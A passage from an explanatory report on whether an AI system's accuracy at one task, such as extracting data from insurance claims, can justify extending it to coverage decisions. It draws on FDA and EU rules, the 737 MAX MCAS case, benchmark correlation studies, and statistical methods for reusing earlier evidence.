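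### When a change of use calls for new evidence

AI systems change often, and an organisation can't repeat every test after every update. Medical device rules deal with this by separating improvements to a device from changes in what it is for. Most devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, and their manufacturers must submit a new application for any major change to the intended use.

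Improvements to an AI device can go through a lighter procedure. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can describe future changes in advance. The manufacturer files this plan with its application to market the device, so the FDA can authorise the device and the planned changes together (National Law Review). The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Other changes may still require a new application.

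The insurer could adopt the same arrangement by deciding in advance that its staff can retrain the extraction system on new invoice layouts if they repeat the accuracy checks and the error rate stays below 1.5%. Using the system to decide coverage would fall outside any such plan, because it changes what the system is for. Writing the plan early means nobody has to argue about which kind of change a proposal is when there is already pressure to approve it.

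Generative AI makes the boundary harder to see. In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that invites comments and does not set policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one risk the FDA paper discusses is uncertainty about the real limits of a device's intended use, since these devices can accept open-ended inputs. An insurer faces the same uncertainty if its extraction system runs on a large language model and has a chat window. A handler could type in a coverage question today and get a fluent answer, and would learn only from the written context of use that nobody has tested those answers.

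It makes sense to evaluate the whole coverage system, even though a supplier might argue that coverage is already half proven because the same underlying model does both jobs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA takes this position on devices, where the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model. A coverage system would have its own instructions, access to records and rules about when to stop and ask, and a fault in any of them could lead to wrong decisions even if the model is good.

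The discussion paper also proposes grading devices by what they do with their outputs. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes four levels: a device may inform without directing, direct someone towards an action, act under a professional's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The FDA would combine this grade with the consequences of a wrong output. On this scale, the invented insurer's extraction system informs, a draft coverage opinion would direct, and the proposal would take the system straight to acting on its own.

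The paper suggests, more questionably, that regulators assess generative AI somewhat as they assess doctors, by testing competence and then confirming it in practice. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who passes can usually handle related problems that the exam left out. The evidence on how people generalise from a model's answers suggests that this inference is much less safe for AI. The second part of the proposal partly answers this objection, because the manufacturer would also have to show that the device works under real or clinically representative conditions. But Lenz notes that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should determine the requirements on which acceptance criteria are based, and Covington notes that it doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

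The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, connects a change of use to legal responsibility. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose assessed.

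Article 25 extends this to customers. If a company buys a system that isn't high-risk and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the duties of a provider once those duties apply. It can't rely on the seller's assessment, which covered a different use. The invented insurer would probably not face this over a damaged kitchen floor, because the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover but doesn't mention decisions on household claims. Article 25 could apply if the insurer started using a document reader to price health policies.

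### The extension of MCAS to low-speed flight

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company extends a function without fully assessing the new use. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

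The low-speed function differed from the original on several of the features that the insurer compared:

| | Original high-speed function | After the extension to low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that trigger it | Angle of attack and g-force | Angle of attack alone at low speed |
| Authority | About 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement at a time | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
| Time to recover from an error | Usually more, at cruising height | Less, soon after take-off |

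Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres, which produce high g-force, and made high g-force a condition for activating it. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without high g-force, so Boeing dropped that condition. One faulty sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could then activate MCAS. The software also had to move the stabiliser further, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

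The US House Transportation Committee investigated the crashes for 18 months. It found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the redesigned system, according to the aviation news site AirInsight. Hours after the redesign won approval, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots, who were best placed to catch an error, didn't know MCAS existed. An alert meant to warn them when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

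Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could fly passengers again. Comparing the old and new inputs in 2016 could have suggested the same change.

Software described as an addition to a familiar system attracts fewer questions than software described as new, whatever it can do. Fierce Electronics reports that in 2013 Boeing employees presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already in use. The committee concluded that Boeing played down the novelty of MCAS to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training.

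The case is an imperfect parallel. MCAS was conventional software, and Boeing extended it before the 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017, so a long record of success didn't mislead anyone. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) presents a report by the committee's majority staff, who also blamed poor technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. A fuller reassessment alone might not have prevented the crashes.

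The insurer could similarly mistake a new function for part of an old one. A supplier could add coverage decisions to the extraction product under the same name and contract, and the insurer's staff might switch the feature on like any other update. The insurer can guard against this by requiring a new written context of use whenever an output starts to serve a different decision, and by assigning the writing to a claims handler who did not propose the change.

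## How well success at one stage predicts success at another

The invented insurer's head of claims has a reasonable argument for expecting good coverage decisions, because AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of the same models on more than a dozen benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when the models are in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding.

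### One general ability or several

Researchers have also studied how many separate abilities are needed to explain these scores. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If one sum captures nearly all of it, the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as of July 2026 and found that the first component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores across the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard, so it isn't independent confirmation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, from only five benchmarks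 and 19 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half the variation, probably because it included more varied tests, such as operating a computer and understanding video.

Zhu also ran a test that is closer to the insurer's problem. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. But the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so this doesn't show how well academic tests alone predict professional work.

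Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark in Epoch's set covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. An insurer choosing between products on sale this year is comparing models much closer in age, so general scores will probably help it less than the reported correlations suggest.

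Even when the average correlation is high, some pairs of tasks can be almost uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which compares tests of the skills that robots need, reports a rank correlation of 0.002 between a test of spatial reasoning from video and a test of perception across several images. Most people would expect those two abilities to be related. The insurer needs to know how closely extraction and coverage are related, and neither the average correlation nor the apparent similarity of the two tasks is enough to establish that.

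It also matters why scores rise together, and Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch also found a second, much smaller component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced maths. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the benefit didn't fully spread to maths.

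If the same general ability underlies both tasks, a system that gets better at extraction should also get better at deciding coverage. If performance depends instead on what developers have trained for, the insurer has to ask whether anyone has worked on coverage. Developers have good reason to train systems to read invoices, because many businesses want software that does this, but they have less reason to train for the wording of one insurer's household policies.

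### Ranking systems and knowing how good one is

Even with an almost perfect correlation, the insurer wouldn't know how accurate its system would be at coverage. The models and scores in the table below are invented.

| | Extraction correct | Coverage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 44% |
| Model B | 80% | 51% |
| Model C | 86% | 56% |
| Model D | 91% | 60% |
| Model E | 96% | 67% |

The models' extraction and coverage scores have a correlation of 0.99, and the five models rank in the same order on both. But every model scores about 30 points lower on coverage than on extraction. An insurer that needed 90% on coverage would have to reject all five, including the one that gets 96% of extractions right.

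The formula for the correlation explains why it misses this drop:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two tasks, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all models. The formula uses only each score's distance from its task's average. If every coverage score falls by 30 points, the average falls by 30 too, so the distances and the correlation stay the same.

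Someone who has both columns can fit a straight line to them and use it to predict a model's accuracy on coverage decisions from its accuracy on extractions. Based on these five models, a sixth that got 88% of extractions right would probably get about 58% of coverage decisions right. But this prediction depends on the other five having already done both tasks.

Zhu's 77% also depends on other models' scores on the hidden benchmark, because Zhu fitted the predictions to them. Zhu put every benchmark on a common scale with an average of zero, so the result shows that a model's position relative to others is fairly predictable on a test that many models have taken. Epoch AI publishes a single index of general capability and converts it into an expected score on each benchmark. The conversion uses a curve fitted to models' existing scores on that benchmark, so a new benchmark has no curve until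 some models have taken it.

No model has been tested on coverage decisions under the invented insurer's own policies. The 5,000 extraction checks all test one system, so they provide one extraction score and no coverage score to compare it with. InsClaimBench scores six models on both single rules and payout decisions, but a line fitted to those scores would apply to its artificial claims, and judging rules is a different task from extraction.

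Correlations are more useful for choosing between systems. If three suppliers offered coverage systems and the insurer could test only one, it would make sense to test the one whose model had the best general scores. That choice could still be wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, notes that two models can swap rank from one domain to another.

### From research ideas to finished projects

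Benchmarks compare separate tests, but Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed the same pieces of work from one stage to the next in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts judged research ideas from an LLM to be more novel than those of human researchers, without knowing who wrote them. Si and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI ideas would also lead to better research.

Forty-three researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, each carried out one randomly assigned idea. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Each then submitted code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed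 the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal, which would explain why both groups fell but not why the AI ideas fell about 1.35 points further. This extra fall was statistically significant on all four measures.

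The human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but those differences weren't significant when each idea counted once. The evidence that AI ideas lost their early lead is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ended up worse than the human ones.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether it would work. One called an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished work could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned. Some AI proposals were hard to carry out as written. The dataset of ethical dilemmas named in one didn't exist. Another drew praise for its plan to have native speakers judge the results, but the researcher used an LLM instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised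 the lack of human judges. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas with the best early scores became the best projects. The correlation between an idea's early overall score and its project's overall score was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Experts' early scores thus predicted project scores poorly, although the study had so few ideas that it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

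This correlation differs from the ones between benchmarks because it compares pieces of work rather than models. The invented insurer could calculate a similar one by checking whether the system decides claims correctly more often when their forms are faultless. Accuracy on forms and accuracy on decisions could be almost unrelated, since a case like the worn seal can have a perfect form and still be difficult to decide.

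The study is limited as evidence about whether to extend AI to other stages. People carried out every project, so it didn't test whether an AI that has good ideas can also run good experiments. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, which may not resemble other research. Researchers given AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them on average, which could account for some of the fall, though reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might propose ideas that hold up better.

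In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine newer models the earlier papers that had apparently led to a published study and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. This suggests that newer models still have a narrower range than researchers do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan didn't carry out the ideas, so their results can't show whether the models' ideas fail more often in practice.

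Judging a plan from its description is also still difficult. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Some of the rewrites may have been better, since nobody tried them, but the judge had no way to tell from the text.

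### Neighbouring stages in software and research

Software projects make it easy to compare stages because they leave a record of each one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether projects would accept code that passes automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in public software projects and are graded by automated tests. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

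To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests.

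Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the original problem. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. An insurer that let its system revise a coverage opinion after a handler's comments might likewise see a smaller gap than one that took the first answer.

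Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more of the software process, from writing code to releasing a finished version. They compared developers on GitHub who had adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

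| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

The researchers also found that new apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not increase.

These figures measure quantity, so they don't show that AI is worse at releasing software than at writing it. People still review code and decide when to release it, and the researchers attribute most of the shrinkage to them. Their model treats AI output and human effort as poor substitutes for each other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

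output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage and H is the human effort that goes into the next one. The exponent comes from the researchers' estimate of how easily one can replace the other, while the equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8 increases output to only 1.24, and no amount of extra AI work can take it past 1.26 unless people do more too.

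The invented insurer could easily run into the same limit. If the system fills in forms ten times faster but the same handlers decide coverage, customers will wait almost as long as before. The head of claims may then see the handlers as the obstacle and want to replace them with AI, whether or not it can decide coverage well.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an AI do both stages. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

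The agents handled all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software gave similar results.

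Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Research quality is hard to score even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, both reviewers were confident that these papers fell well short, and they gave specific criticisms.

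### What predicts a drop

The studies by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues both go from work that is fairly easy to check to work that takes expert judgement to assess. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but a maintainer also considers whether it will be easy to work with in five years. When several of the computers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and could see that its repair had worked. It had no comparable way to confirm that it had answered the research question. A drop in performance seems more likely when the new stage has no clear measure of success, particularly if the old stage had one.

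That would be a problem for coverage decisions, where even experienced handlers sometimes disagree. But some claims are harder than others. If a policy expired a month before the loss, the decision is nearly as easy to check as a date. The invented insurer could reasonably expect a small drop on claims like that and a larger one on cases like the worn seal, so a test that mixed them together could hide the larger drop.

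Giving an AI a way to measure its success may not be enough for it to succeed. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to rethink the experiments, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

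A drop also seems more likely when the first measure omits something the next stage depends on. Early reviewers in the ideation study couldn't see experimental results, and the extraction checks don't test whether the system understands the policy. Before relying on a good score, the insurer can list what must be true for the coverage decision to be right, then cross out what the extraction checks already cover. They cover dates and sums, so the insurer would still need to check whether the system interprets "sudden" correctly.

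These patterns come from a handful of studies, most of them about software or AI research. Researchers tend to study stages where they suspect a gap, and nobody has taken a random sample of neighbouring stages to see how often performance falls. The results are also in different units (points on a ten-point scale, percentage points and growth in output), so the insurer can't average them into an expected drop in performance for coverage.

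### Which gaps newer models have narrowed

METR's study included models released between 2024 and late 2025, and the later ones did better on both test scores and maintainer acceptance. Much of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. But the gap between test scores and acceptance didn't clearly shrink. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, although this difference was only weakly significant and was much smaller among the leading models alone. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now about a year old, so the 24-point gap may not describe current systems.

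Newer coding tools have increased both the amount of code and the number of finished products, but the gap between these two stages has widened. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. For each 10% increase in commits, releases rose by almost 3% with autocomplete and by less than 2% with the full set of tools.

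The research experiment used much more recent models and suggests that engineering has improved faster than experts expected. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before sharing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't. The group gave a median 30% chance that the agents would write an acceptable paper, and neither agent did. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which could show whether performance at the second stage is catching up.

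The best evidence for insurance is still InsClaimBench, where GPT-5.6-Sol scored about 15 points lower on payout decisions than on single rules. A newer model could narrow that gap, or widen it by improving on single rules first.

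## How much the existing record can count

Suppose the invented insurer runs a small trial in which the system decides coverage on 150 closed claims, and experienced handlers judge 12 of its decisions wrong. That is an error rate of 8%, compared with 1.2% for extraction. The insurer now has a long record for extraction and a short one for coverage decisions. It can pool them, discard the earlier record, or discount the earlier record so that it counts as fewer cases.

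| Treatment of the extraction record | Errors | Cases | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool (count all 5,000 cases) | 72 | 5,150 | 1.4% |
| Discount (count it as 100 cases) | 13.2 | 250 | 5.3% |
| Discard | 12 | 150 | 8.0% |

If the insurer accepted an error rate of up to 5%, it would approve the system after pooling but reject it after discounting or discarding, even though the system and the evidence are the same each time.

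### Why pooling hides the problem

Pooling gives every case equal weight, and the insurer has 33 extraction checks for each coverage decision. Even if the system had got all 150 coverage decisions wrong, the pooled error rate would be only 4.1%.

The pooled figure also looks more precise than it is. The 95% confidence interval for 72 errors in 5,150 cases runs from about 1.1% to 1.8%, while the interval for the trial alone runs from roughly 4% to 14%. The pooled interval is narrow because almost all the cases come from extraction, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty in the error rate for coverage.

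Pooling the two sets of results makes sense only if both measure the same error rate, and the trial is enough to rule that out. At a rate of 1.2%, 150 decisions would contain about two errors on average, and fewer than one trial in a million would contain twelve or more errors.

Results from the same task, however, can be added to the existing record. If checkers also examined the forms for the 150 trial claims and found two with errors, the insurer could add these results to the extraction record, bringing the total to 62 errors in 5,150 forms.

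Even for extraction, the 5,000 checks may provide less evidence than 5,000 independent checks would. For example, 1,000 of the claims might have followed one hailstorm and included invoices from the same repair firm. If the system could read one of those invoices, it could probably read them all. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that treating related results as independent can lead to very optimistic conclusions about reliability, although in some cases it does little harm.

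### Discarding and discounting

Discarding the extraction record avoids these problems but leaves the insurer with 150 cases and wide uncertainty. It can also be expensive where changes are frequent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that repeating extensive road tests for every new version or use of a self-driving car seems unaffordable. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue more generally that results from before a change are usually still relevant, only less so. The main difficulty is estimating how much less relevant they are.

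A discount puts a number on it. If w is the weight of one extraction check relative to one coverage decision, the combined error rate is

(12 + 60w) / (150 + 5,000w).

Pooling the whole record sets w at 1, and discarding it sets w at 0. Counting the record as 100 cases sets w at 0.02. That assumes 50 extraction checks are as informative about coverage as one coverage decision, which nobody at the insurer has measured.

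Small changes in the discount can change the decision. Counting the existing record as 120 cases instead of 100 lowers the combined error rate from 5.3%, which is above a 5% limit, to just under 5%. Someone who wants the system approved could easily find reasons for the larger number after seeing the trial results. A smaller trial would make it even easier to get the system approved this way. If the system got 2 of 20 coverage decisions wrong, adding the old record as 100 cases would lower the error rate from 10% to 2.7%.

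Another problem with the discount is that it reduces the old record's weight but keeps 1.2% as the best guess about coverage. Evidence from other stages, including the InsClaimBench results, suggests a higher rate. Giving the old record any weight above zero therefore pulls the insurer's estimate towards 1.2%, which is probably the wrong direction.

Whoever proposes the extension should therefore have to justify the discount before the trial. A good justification would use cases where the insurer knows how similar systems performed at both stages. The proposer should also show the result under several discounts, so the person approving the extension can see whether the choice changes the decision. Salako and colleagues, writing about the assumptions in their own method, call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick whichever assumption gives the most favourable result. The invented insurer has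 no earlier pair of stages to learn from, so it has no good grounds for giving the existing record any weight.

A combined total also doesn't show what kinds of errors the system made. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor would need after one failure to regain a cautious assessor's confidence. The number was finite if the assessor didn't know which kind of failure had happened. If the assessor did know, but had no evidence about how often each kind occurs, no number was enough, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. Leaving out the kind of failure therefore made a calculation that was meant to be cautious too optimistic. The insurer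 should at least count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics is a more careful way to combine two records. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. With two records, the prior has to cover every combination of old and new failure rates, and few people could justify so many probabilities.

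In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend and considers every prior consistent with them, called the admissible priors. The assessor then reports the lowest confidence that any admissible prior would give.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the weather, light and traffic change. Let x be the unknown probability that the car fails in a random winter scenario, and y the same for summer. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that y is at most 1 in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

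- There is a probability θ = 0.8 that x is at most 1 in 10,000, and the same probability that y is.
- There is a probability φ = 0.9 that y is no greater than x.

The value of φ reflects an estimate that difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

Suppose the car completes m winter scenarios and n summer scenarios without a failure. Each combination of x and y then has the weight

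prior probability × (1 − x)^m × (1 − y)^n.

The assessor's confidence is the total weight of the combinations in which y is at most 1 in 1,000, divided by the total weight of all combinations. The method finds the admissible prior that makes this fraction smallest.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises the worst-case confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so the winter record counts for roughly an eighth of its size, even though the same car is doing the same task. Most of the final confidence comes from θ, which the assessor had before counting either set of scenarios.

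These figures should be read with some caution. The prior below satisfies all the stated beliefs and follows the worst cases that Salako and colleagues derived in 2021. The last column shows the weights after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

| Winter failure rate (x) | Summer failure rate (y) | Prior probability | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.621 |
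| 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.082 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as winter | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the first and last rows meet the summer requirement, so the confidence is 0.621 / 0.733, or about 0.847. The worst case can't be higher than this, yet the published figure is 0.899. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof for brevity, so the difference may come from an assumption they don't state. Without any winter driving, the same prior gives 0.827, so the 1,000 winter scenarios raise the confidence by only two percentage points.

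The old record helps so little because it is no evidence against the table's second row, where the car is perfect in winter and poor in summer. Driving 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure does make the third row much less likely, because a car with that failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

A longer winter record can reduce the worst-case confidence. After 10,000 winter scenarios without a failure, this prior gives a confidence of 0.755, because a better winter record makes the second row a more likely explanation. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in an example about fatal accidents, where confidence in the new setting peaked after roughly 460 to 530 million accident-free miles in the old one, depending on the assumptions, and then fell.

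It seems odd for good results to lower confidence, and for a car in two seasons it probably is odd. An assessor who thinks so can add a belief that rules out the second row, if there is evidence for that belief. For the insurer, the second row corresponds to a system that is almost perfect at extraction and poor at coverage. That possibility isn't odd, and another 50,000 extraction checks would not help rule it out.

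The insurer couldn't use the published formula directly because it covers only records without failures, and both of the insurer's records contain errors. A more general version would still need a value of θ for coverage, which the insurer can't get from its success at extraction. Salako and Zhao show that testing can be futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because even favourable results eventually reduce that confidence.

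### When "no worse than" is a reasonable claim

In the car example, the winter record helps only because the assessor believes summer driving is probably no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues change only the system's surroundings and leave changes to the system for future work. The insurer would be changing the task, so it needs a separate reason to believe the system will be no worse at coverage than at extraction.

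Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that can support a "no worse than" claim. Developers may have fixed known faults, added an independent safety monitor, or built a replacement with more reliable methods. None of these makes the claim certain. For example, fixing a fault sometimes introduces another, so the assessor's confidence should reflect how often similar fixes have made systems worse.

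A change in the mix of cases can also support the claim. If t is the share of cases of each type and q is the failure rate for that type, the overall failure rate is

Σ t × q.

Suppose the invented insurer's system gets 0.5% of forms wrong when a claim's documents are typed and 4% wrong when they are handwritten. If 80% of claims are typed, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.2%. If typed claims rise to 90%, the rate falls to 0.85%. The insurer can predict this improvement without new tests, as long as the system still reads each type of document as well as before.

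This argument doesn't work for coverage, because the extraction error rates give no value of q for any type of coverage decision. The other kinds of evidence that Salako and colleagues describe don't help either, since they all compare two versions of a system, or two settings, for the same job.

A more useful comparison would be with the claims handlers who do the job now. The insurer can test the claim that the AI is no worse than its handlers at deciding coverage, and this claim is closer to what customers care about. But the extraction record doesn't support it, and claims experts did much better than GPT-5.6-Sol on payout decisions in InsClaimBench, which counts against it.

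Even strong confidence in a "no worse than" claim guarantees less than it seems to. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure rate r and an assessor who is confident to degree c that the new system is no worse. If the assessor is right, the new failure rate is at most r. If the assessor is wrong, it could be as high as 100%. The highest expected failure rate is therefore

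c × r + (1 − c) × 1.

With r at 1.2% and c at 90%, this comes to 11.1%. Raising c to 99% lowers it to 2.2%. If the insurer were only 20% confident that coverage would go as well as extraction, the result would be about 80%, which is too high to be useful.

This bound is very pessimistic, since people would notice almost immediately if a system got every coverage decision wrong. A few direct tests can lower it greatly. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is 11.1% before testing and about 0.5% after ten successful tests. More tests bring it closer to 0.1% but never below that, because the assessor has not claimed a lower failure rate for the old system.

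Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system was either excellent or terrible, and nobody knew which. A terrible system would soon fail a test, so a run of successes would be evidence that the system was excellent. Now suppose the new system is excellent if the old one was excellent, but mediocre if the old one was terrible. The new system is no worse than the old one, but a mediocre system could pass many tests, so the same run of successes is weaker evidence that the new system is excellent.

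### "Proven in use" arguments

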